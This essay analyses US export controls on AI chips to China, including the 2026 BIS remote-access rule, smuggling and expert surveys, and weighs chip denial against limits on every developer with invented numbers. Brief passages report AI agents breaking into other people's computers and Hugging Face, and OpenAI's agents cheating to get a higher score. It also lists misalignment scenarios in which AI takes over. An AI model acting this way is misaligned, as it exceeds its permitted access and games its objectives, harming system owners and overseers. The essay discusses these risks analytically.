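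To reduce diversion, BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. It already required one for about 40 other countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so a supplier to an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a license under the data-center control if the company will rent too much computing power to Chinese customers.

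The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers, and this part affects some allies too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers can't qualify as "authorized" under the rule, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

BIS will decide applications for the data-center licenses case by case. It will therefore not presume denial when a Chinese company wants to rent B300s in Malaysia, although it does when the company wants to buy them for use in China. The rule could end most large-scale renting or only add paperwork, depending on how many licenses BIS grants.

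The rule could also fail in court. BIS used to advise cloud companies that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access but that Congress has not passed. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS also claims that the 2023 rules already required a license whenever a Chinese company was the main user of a foreign data center, which would mean that many existing arrangements were already illegal. Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable".

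Another gap is that the rule applies to exports, so it does not by its terms restrict a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data center.

### Headquarters and conduct

The headquarters test doesn't depend on anything a company does. A Chinese company remains within its scope even if it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, guards them against theft and keeps their parameters private. American companies whose AI agents broke into other people's computers in 2026 can still rent as many chips as they can afford.

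The list of countries isn't specific to AI either, because BIS borrowed it from the arms embargoes. It includes Haiti and the Central African Republic, which have no frontier developers, but not the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy with large data centers of the kind Amodei worries about. (Chip shipments to the Emirates need a license under a separate provision.)

BIS can write rules about conduct. The data-center control exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online retailers and social media companies, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. Buyers of H200s in China must show that they have adequate security procedures. But these conditions are minor, and neither concerns the safety of a model.

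A rule could instead require any developer, whatever its nationality, to have a license to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer would get the license only by passing outside tests of its security and its model's dangerous capabilities. The two rules would treat customers of a data center in Malaysia as follows.

| Customer and use | November 2026 rule | Hypothetical training-run rule |
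|---|---|---|
| Chinese company running a customer-service chatbot on 1,000 H100s | License | No license |
| American company training a frontier model without outside tests | No license because of this customer | Refused |
| Chinese company training a frontier model with outside tests | License, decided case by case | License on the same terms as an American company |
| Chinese company retraining an open-weight model to help with bioweapons on 100 H100s | No license | No license |

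The training-run rule would be better suited to preventing misalignment and accidents, because it would apply to dangerous models wherever their developers are based. Neither rule would cover the fourth customer, whose project needs too little computing power.

But a training-run rule would be harder to enforce. A seller can usually find out who owns a customer before shipping chips, but the training run happens afterwards, and a developer could underreport the number of operations or split the run between sites. The rule would also do little about power concentration, because a government could order a company to pass every test and then hand over the model, so the headquarters test makes sense for someone mainly worried about the state behind the company.

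The United States briefly had rules closer to the training-run approach. The AI Diffusion Rule let approved data-center operators import chips more easily if they accepted conditions. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile in August 2026, included a clause on "Advanced AI Training" that prohibited certain activities without authorization. They also barred some operators from placing more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one country outside a list of allies. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The November rule formally repealed most of it, including this program, the country tiers and the control on model parameters, and the remaining controls rely more heavily on nationality.

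### Rented and smuggled chips

National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips as controls on China tightened. Much of that computing power served Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has argued for tighter controls, estimates that remote access could supply up to a quarter of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2026.

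We can roughly convert that share into time. Suppose the computing power available to Chinese developers doubles every year (an invented rate). Losing a quarter of it would set them back about five months, the time it takes to grow from 75 to 100. If it triples every year, the setback is about three months. But rented chips are probably newer than the average chip in China and more useful for large training runs. If they provided half the computing power for those runs, losing them would set developers back a full year at the first rate.

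All these figures are based on the assumption that the rule ends remote access completely and nothing replaces it. But some Chinese companies will get licenses, and others may turn to smuggling, which the November rule makes more attractive. As National Law Review remarks, companies had little reason to smuggle chips into China while renting them nearby seemed legal.

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Smuggling would hardly matter at the bottom of that range but would undo much of what the controls achieve at the top. Some very recent chips have also got through. Haslam (2026), in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, reports that B300s turned up in a data center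 used by state-owned China Telecom. Each B300 has more than three times the TPP of an H100, so smugglers can supply the same computing power with fewer chips.

The rule's success therefore depends partly on foreign governments. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia will make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use, which should make missing chips easier to notice. The Commerce Department says it may impose measures such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Such measures might improve enforcement, but they could also encourage those countries to buy Chinese chips once good ones are available.

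### How far Chinese models trail

CAISI estimated in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier. AISI estimated a slightly smaller gap in hacking, four to seven months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. These groups used different tests, so we can't tell whether the gap has grown or shrunk recently, though it clearly hasn't grown to years.

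A stable gap could mean that the controls don't work, or that they have kept China from catching up. To tell which, we would have to know how good Chinese models would be if their developers could buy any chip they liked. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. He had an interest in seeing the embargo lifted, but his claim is plausible, since DeepSeek had a wealthy hedge fund behind it.

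DeepSeek's success in early 2025 is weak evidence that the controls had failed, though critics often cite it as proof. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, chips with slower connections that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Companies use chips for years, so the stricter rules would mostly affect models trained later. By then Chinese companies were renting chips abroad, so nobody has yet seen what the controls would do if they worked as intended.

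Chips don't explain all of the gap, because American companies also have more money and have been training frontier models for longer. Distillation, which here means training on the outputs of American models, may keep Chinese companies closer to the frontier than their computing power would suggest. Stricter chip controls wouldn't change that unless American companies also blocked distillation.

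Chip shortages may limit how widely Chinese companies can use their models more than how good the models are. A company needs only one successful training run to produce a model, but it needs chips for every user and agent it serves afterwards. The total number of chips in China therefore matters to anyone worried about a government running millions of hacking agents, even if the best Chinese model is only a few months behind.

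### Delay and prevention

Even if the controls caused the whole eight-month gap, which surely overstates their effect, they would only have delayed the danger from Chinese models. A dangerous ability that first appeared in an American model in January would appear in a Chinese one in September instead of at about the same time.

An eight-month lead can still be useful, depending on the danger. Software companies could use that time to fix many of the flaws that a new model can find, as the companies with early access to Claude Mythos tried to do. Eight months is much too short to rebuild a country's defenses against pandemics. For misalignment, the lead's usefulness depends on whether American developers spend it on safety work, as the argument for a lead assumes they will.

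Delay could come close to prevention if a lead in AI helps whoever holds it get further ahead, as Anthropic expects. The gap has been steady since 2023, but this effect wouldn't show yet if AI has only recently begun to speed up research. Prevention would also require the controls to last until the lead was secure, and American policy on chips for China has rarely stayed the same for more than a year.

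### Chinese chipmaking

Critics argue that the controls will eventually give China more computing power than it would have had without them. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies generally preferred Nvidia's chips, so Chinese designers such as Huawei struggled to sell theirs. The controls gave those designers a large protected market. Their sales pay for better designs, and customers who switch help improve the software for Chinese chips.

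The dispute is partly about timing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chip denial cuts China's computing power by 25% today but raises its annual growth from 100% to 120%. China would make up the loss in about three years, and after ten it would have nearly twice as much computing power as it would have had without the controls. Accepting this might be reasonable for someone who expects the most dangerous models within two years, but not for someone who expects them in the late 2030s.

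Supporters of the controls reply that China was going to build its own chips anyway. Its "Made in China 2025" plan, which set targets for making more advanced technology at home, dates from 2015. Beijing's reluctance to buy H200s also suggests this. If the Chinese government wants independence from Nvidia whether or not it can buy American chips, selling them would add to China's computing power now without slowing its chip industry much.

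The controls are also meant to slow China's chip industry directly. China can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits, and the restrictions on memory chips affect Huawei's products as well as Nvidia's. Huawei has relied partly on chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made for an intermediary without knowing where they would end up. This suggests that Chinese factories couldn't yet meet demand. The new restrictions on foreign factories are meant to prevent such purchases.

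I think the supporters have the better argument about the next few years, because making advanced chips without the best tools is difficult and slow. But their argument depends on restricting chipmaking tools at least as firmly as finished chips. Denying the chips while selling the tools would give Chinese manufacturers both a protected market and the means to supply it.

### Cooperation with China

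Chip controls may also make it harder for the United States and China to agree on limits to dangerous AI. American politicians often describe the controls as a way to defeat China. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, calls China "our foremost enemy" and welcomes the November rule for protecting America's lead in the AI race. His statement doesn't mention AI safety, so Chinese officials who read it have little reason to think that better safety practices would get their companies more chips.

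The controls have led to retaliation at least once. In October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that the electronics and defense industries need. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. The American suspension was due to end in November 2026, but BIS has extended it to January 10, 2027, according to PRIA's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech*, a summary from a website that tracks regulations. A control isn't a dependable safeguard against dangerous AI if Washington trades it for access to metals.

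But the controls haven't prevented all cooperation. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on the risks of frontier AI, about two weeks after BIS announced the tougher rules of October 2023. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. These agreements show that the two governments can still talk. But neither required China to give up much or limited what its companies could train, so they don't show that the governments could agree on anything difficult.

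American chips might even help to get such an agreement, because Chinese companies want them. BIS would have to offer more chips in return for specific behavior, such as outside testing or keeping the most dangerous models' parameters private. Case-by-case review would allow that bargain, but the headquarters test alone doesn't, because a company can't easily change its nationality. For example, BIS could license a Malaysian data center to serve a Chinese developer on the condition that the developer accepts inspections, though it would need some way to check compliance inside China. BIS could try this with the first applications from existing data centers, which are due by February.

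## Weighing the four types against each other

Whether bargaining over chips is better than refusing them depends on how likely each type of catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and how much the developer's identity changes the odds. Experts' estimates of how likely each type is vary widely. None of their published figures compares the risk when an American developer leads in AI with the risk when a Chinese one does, and a short calculation shows that this comparison matters more to chip denial than the overall level of risk.

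### Safety researchers in 2020

In an August 2020 survey, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and to divide 100% probability among five scenarios and "other". Of those researchers, 75 replied.

Three of the scenarios were forms of misalignment. In one, a single hostile AI quickly takes over the world. In another, many AIs learn to seek influence and eventually push people aside. In the third, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure until people permanently lose some of their influence. The other two scenarios were deliberate misuse and a war made possible by AI. Neither accidents nor permanent dictatorship had its own scenario, though a respondent could have counted a dictatorship as misuse.

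The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Respondents disagreed strongly despite the similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The median respondent put 50% on the three misalignment scenarios combined. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

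Each percentage is the chance that a catastrophe, if one happens, is of that type. Someone who thinks the total risk is 10% and assigns half of it to misalignment thinks there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe from misalignment.

The sample was also unusual because the respondents already worked on AI safety or governance, as Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out, so they had presumably taken the danger seriously before the survey. The same post describes a survey from 2012–2014 in which people in speculative fields, such as the philosophy of AI, put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7%. The choice of experts can therefore change the estimate by a factor of about three.

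### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, released in September 2026, covers a much wider group. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

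In the best-known survey question, researchers estimate the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their mean answer was 18.3% and their median 10%, up from a median of 5% a year earlier. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, quotes this wording and put the same question to 241 language models, but warns that their answers probably echo published polls. The question doesn't separate the four types. A takeover by misaligned AI clearly counts, but respondents may have disagreed about whether permanent rule by a small group does.

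Survey respondents also rated their concern about particular scenarios over the next thirty years. Between 69% and 72% expressed substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and a similar share did about authoritarian governments using AI to control their people. Only 46% were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. The most respondents, 83%, were that concerned about the spread of false information.

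More of these researchers worry about misuse and power concentration than about misalignment. But concern mixes likelihood with severity. Someone might be extremely concerned about deepfakes because they are already common, and less concerned about misaligned AI because it seems remote, even if it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The percentages measure how many people worry about each scenario, which is a poor guide to the expected harm from each.

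The low response rate adds further doubt. About 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. If such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else (an invented figure), they would make up about 34% of those invited. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate its robustness. The result also depends on how the question is worded. In the previous round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the share giving at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% across the versions asked.

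The answers are also old, since AI Impacts collected them in December 2024, long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Most still thought the major risks came from how people would use AI. But 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. A sample of 103 is too small to show whether opinion has changed.

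### A ranking of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to comparing the four types. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons, and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three rounds. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, first if companies and governments carried on as they were, and then if they made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

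| Risk in the study | Nearest type | No new efforts | Cost-effective efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | Power concentration | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Race effect | 17% | 7% |

The order of the first three rows means little. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks, about 15% to 28%, overlaps with the one for power centralization, 12% to 25%. The study's closest match for accidents, "AI system safety failures", was not among the five most severe risks. But the experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

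The definitions make the figures hard to apply here. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm to institutions, such as a global collapse of democracy, so a cyberattack that killed nobody would count if the losses were large enough. "Power centralization" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert who expected a few companies to become enormously rich could give a high figure without expecting anyone to seize a government. Saeri and colleagues warn that the experts may have pictured different kinds of harm when rating the same risk.

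Other forecasts are lower, especially for more extreme harms. Saeri and colleagues mention the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. In forecasting tournaments that counted only events killing hundreds of millions of people, the estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues consider their own results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, since it would allow the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks to be about 2%.

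### From likelihood to expected harm

To use figures like these in a decision about chips, we need to separate the overall risk from the part that depends on who leads. Suppose either actor A or actor B will lead in AI. For each type of catastrophe, let a be its chance if A leads, b its chance if B leads, and L its severity. Let q be the chance that B leads. The expected harm, added up over all four types, is

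H = Σ L[(1 − q)a + qb].

The part in square brackets can also be written as a + q(b − a). It is the risk under A plus the extra risk from B, multiplied by the chance that B leads. If denying chips to B lowers q by d, expected harm therefore falls by

d × Σ L(b − a).

Denial reduces total harm only if this saving is larger than R, the harm from any race effect that denial causes.

The reduction in risk depends on the gap b − a, whatever the level of a. If a type of catastrophe is equally likely whoever leads, changing the leader doesn't make it less likely, even if its chance is 50%.

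This is why the surveys can't settle the question. Their respondents estimated the risk in a world where either country might lead, which corresponds to (1 − q)a + qb. If B has a 30% chance of leading, the 18% estimate for power centralization fits a world where a and b are both 18% and there is no gap. It fits equally well if a is 12.4% and b is 31%, which would make B two and a half times as dangerous, with a gap of nearly 19 points.

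AI researchers might not be the right people to estimate b − a. For power concentration, b − a depends on how courts, armies and ruling parties behave, which machine learning researchers don't usually study. The political scientists who rate democracies know more about that but less about what AI will be able to do.

### An invented example

In the example below, all the numbers are invented, and the four types of catastrophe are equally severe. Developer A might be American and developer B Chinese. Denying chips to B lowers its chance of leading from 30% to 10%.

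| Type | Chance if A leads | Chance if B leads | Gap | Saved by denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 10% | 11% | 1 point | 0.2 points |
| Misuse | 3% | 5% | 2 points | 0.4 points |
| Accident | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 0.2 points |
| Power concentration | 4% | 10% | 6 points | 1.2 points |
| Total | 19 | 29 | 10 points | 2 points |

Expected harm falls from 22 points to 20. (The totals are expected numbers of catastrophes per hundred, not the chance of at least one, because more than one could happen.)

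Misalignment is the largest risk in the table, but it accounts for only a tenth of the reduction in risk from denying chips. Power concentration accounts for 60%. Denial would lower misalignment risk from 10.3% to 10.1%, so for someone who cares only about misalignment, a race effect of more than 0.2 points would make denial harmful. For someone who cares about all four types, the race effect could be up to ten times as large before denial became harmful.

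The example also assumes that B is more dangerous in every row. Someone might think the Chinese Communist Party would stop a threatening AI sooner than Washington would, and so put the misalignment risk at 8% if B leads. The total gap would then be 7 points and the saving 1.4. But someone who holds that view and cares only about misalignment should oppose denial even without a race effect, because denial would put the developer they consider more dangerous in the lead.

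Setting d at 20 points may be too generous, because the controls so far seem to have caused delays of months rather than years. If denial lowered B's chance of leading by only 5 points, it would save half a point in total. The race effect might not shrink in proportion, because a rival may resent an attempt to hold it back even if the attempt fails. Leaky controls could therefore provoke most of the hostility that tight ones would, with little of the benefit.

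### How the level of risk comes back in

The level of misalignment risk doesn't affect how much risk denying chips removes, but it does affect how much risk a race adds. If developers respond to competition by cutting safety work, that probably raises the existing risk by some percentage rather than by a fixed number of points.

Suppose denial increases the risk of misalignment by 5% of its starting value (another invented figure). If the starting risk is 1%, denial adds 0.05 percentage points, far less than the 2 points it saves. If the starting risk is 10%, it adds half a point. At 40%, the added risk equals the saving, and at 50%, denial adds 2.5 points and does more harm than good. Two people who agree completely about China can therefore disagree about denying chips because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

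There is little evidence to settle that disagreement. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, called the evidence for misaligned AI that seeks power "concerning but inconclusive". She found many cases of AI systems satisfying the letter of a goal while missing its purpose, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. Researchers she interviewed gave more weight to conceptual arguments than to experiments. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 strengthen the evidence that systems will cheat in dangerous ways. But the agents seem to have acted mostly to get a higher score, so the incidents don't show that future systems will seek lasting power.

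Severity can also reverse the result. Suppose the race effect adds half a point of misalignment risk and nothing else. If all four types are equally severe, denial still reduces total risk by 1.5 points. Now suppose catastrophic misalignment is ten times as bad as any other type, perhaps because it would kill everyone. Before counting the race effect, the saving from denial rises to 3.8 units, since the one-point gap in misalignment risk now counts as ten. But the half point added by the race counts as five, which is more than the saving. Denial does more harm than good once misalignment is more than six times as bad as the other types.

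Someone who instead thinks permanent dictatorship is the worst outcome should favor denial more strongly. If power concentration were five times as bad as each of the other types, denial would save 6.8 units, far more than the half unit lost to the race.

R could also be negative. If a larger lead made developers feel safe enough to slow down, denial would reduce misalignment risk in both ways, and even someone who cares only about that risk might support it. This can happen in race models, but only when the leader takes the danger seriously and the follower doesn't become much more afraid of losing.

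### Seizing power takes an obedient AI

The four types are related, although the table presents them as if they weren't. A dictator can't use AI to rule a country if the AI doesn't obey him. If developers fail to control very capable AI, the likely result is a misalignment catastrophe, and it matters much less who hoped to give the orders.

To correct for this, we can treat the 4% and 10% for power concentration as the chances that somebody seizes power if the AI can be controlled, and multiply them by the chance that control succeeds. If control succeeds 90% of the time for both developers, the chances become 3.6% and 9%, and the gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to 5.4. If it succeeds only 10% of the time for both, the chances become 0.4% and 1%, and the gap shrinks to 0.6 points.

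The correction barely matters to an optimist who puts the chance of control at 90%, since denial still reduces risk by almost 1.9 points. For a pessimist who thinks control will probably fail, the reduction is about 0.9 points, and only 0.12 of that comes from power concentration. If this pessimist also puts the chance of catastrophic misalignment at around 90%, a race effect of one point would outweigh that reduction. It is inconsistent to believe both that nobody can control superintelligence and that China would use it to rule the world, unless the second belief is about less capable AI.

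That exception matters because a government could use controllable AI for surveillance or propaganda years before anyone builds a system that escapes control. Misuse could also come that early, since a terrorist doesn't need a superintelligence, so the correction doesn't change the misuse row.

The two developers might also differ in how well they control their models. If control succeeded 90% of the time for A but only 50% of the time for B, the gap in power concentration would fall to 1.4 points, because B's government would often fail to get an AI that obeys it. But the gap in misalignment would grow to about 40 points, a far better reason for denying B chips. Tests of models from both countries don't show a difference nearly that large, though one is still possible in more capable models.

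The estimate also needs adjusting because a Chinese government in second place could still use AI to repress its own citizens. If such repression accounts for half of the six-point gap, denial affects only the other three points and saves 0.6 points on power concentration instead of 1.2.

### One more company with a dangerous model

The formula also assumes that harm depends on who leads, but much of the misuse risk can come from anyone with a capable model.

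Suppose five developers already have such a model, and each has an independent 3% chance of enabling a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14.1%. A sixth developer with a 5% chance would add 4.3 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a sixth developer with the usual 3%. So about 60% of the benefit of keeping out the more dangerous developer comes from having one fewer developer with the model, and the remaining 40%, or 1.7 points, comes from that developer's higher risk.

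This correction can make denial look better. If denial had a 20% chance of keeping B from ever having such a model, it would save nearly 0.9 points, about twice the 0.4 in the table. But most of that benefit would come from having one fewer developer, so denying chips to an American company would achieve it too.

However, denying chips might only delay B. If the risk from B is spread evenly over ten years, a delay of eight months removes about 7% of it, or 0.3 points.

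The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since the same attacker could try several models. At the other extreme, if every attacker used the model with the weakest safeguards, the total risk would be 5% with B and 3% without it. Chip denial that kept B out would then lower the risk by 2 percentage points, entirely because B's safeguards are weaker than the others'. But if a sixth company elsewhere had safeguards as weak as B's, removing B would not lower the risk, because attackers would switch to that company's model. A French open-weight model that rarely refuses requests could have this effect.

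### Limits on everyone

The main alternative is to limit all developers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an extreme version, in which the United States and China lead a coalition that stops progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence.

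Their draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each needed more than that, so the ban would cover new training runs on the scale of models that already exist. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. By comparison, BIS's rule of November 2026 lets a foreign data center give Chinese companies access to 757 H100s without a license. The agreement would still include export controls, but a country could escape them by joining.

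Scher and colleagues say their proposal is mainly a response to misalignment, but they expect it would also reduce misuse and other dangers, so people with different worries might support it. They think a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

In the invented example, a limit that halved every risk would lower expected harm by 11 points, from 22 to 11, while denial would lower it by 2. The limit would therefore be the better choice if it had more than about an 18% chance of being adopted and working, provided that a failed attempt did no harm. For someone who cares only about misalignment, a 4% chance would be enough, because denial reduces that risk so little.

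But if the United States slowed down for an agreement that China then ignored, China's chance of leading might rise by 10 points, which would add a point of expected harm. The limit would then need a 25% chance of success to beat denial. The limit might also create new dangers. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead and open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they consider this risk smaller than the risk on the current course.

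In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would be much milder than a treaty with China, but it would apply to domestic companies.

Governments can also respond to a dangerous American model by excluding foreigners. Shortly after the institute's survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension might reduce misuse by foreign attackers, but it would do little about misalignment, since the models would remain as capable as before and Americans could keep using them.

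A government could deny chips to Chinese companies and also support limits on everyone, but denial may change the chance of an agreement. Suppose the chance of a limit that halves all risks is 30% if the United States sells chips and 10% if it refuses. Expected harm is then 18.7 points with sales and 19 points with denial, so the lost chance of cooperation slightly outweighs the benefit of denial.

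If denial instead raised the chance of an agreement from 10% to 30%, expected harm would be 17 points with denial and 20.9 without it. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic expect denial to make an agreement more likely, but a larger lead also gives the United States more to lose by accepting equal limits. The effect of denial on negotiations could therefore matter more than its direct effect on who leads, and there is little evidence on whether it helps or hurts them.

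### Which beliefs favor which policy

Most people who disagree about chip denial probably disagree about more than one of these numbers. The table shows what follows from some common combinations of beliefs.

| Beliefs | Policy they favor |
|---|---|
| AI can probably be controlled, power concentration is the worst danger, and American institutions would restrain whoever led | Denial by nationality |
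| Misalignment is likely whoever builds the model, and denial would intensify the race | Limits on everyone |
| Misalignment is likely, but American companies would use a longer lead for safety work | Denial, with rules that make American companies use the lead that way |
| Open-weight models will enable terrorists, and companies in several countries will release them | Limits on releasing dangerous models, wherever the developer is based |
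| Accidents are the main danger, and they depend on a company's procedures | Safety requirements and incident reporting for every developer |
| All four types are very unlikely, or neither policy would work | Neither, at least on safety grounds |

The first row holds only if all of its assumptions do. If American institutions would not restrain the winner, a stays close to b, and changing the leader gains little. If AI can't be controlled, a human seizure of power is unlikely under either leader.

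The third row is close to Amodei's position, and it works only if somebody does spend the lead on safety.

In the fourth row, denying chips to Chinese companies could still help if they were the only ones likely to release dangerous open-weight models. The risk would come from the releases, so a Chinese company that kept its models closed and monitored their use would not pose the same risk.

Some people may favor neither policy because they trust the lower forecasts. If every risk in the example were a twentieth as large, denial would reduce the total by a tenth of a percentage point. For a catastrophe that killed a million people, that would mean 1,000 fewer expected deaths. But the drawbacks that the formula leaves out, such as lost sales and retaliation over rare earths, would then weigh more heavily. Others accept that the risks are high but think chip controls leak too much to change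 who leads, and that no global inspection system would be both effective and safe. They would do better to support measures that don't depend on chips, such as vaccines and more secure software.
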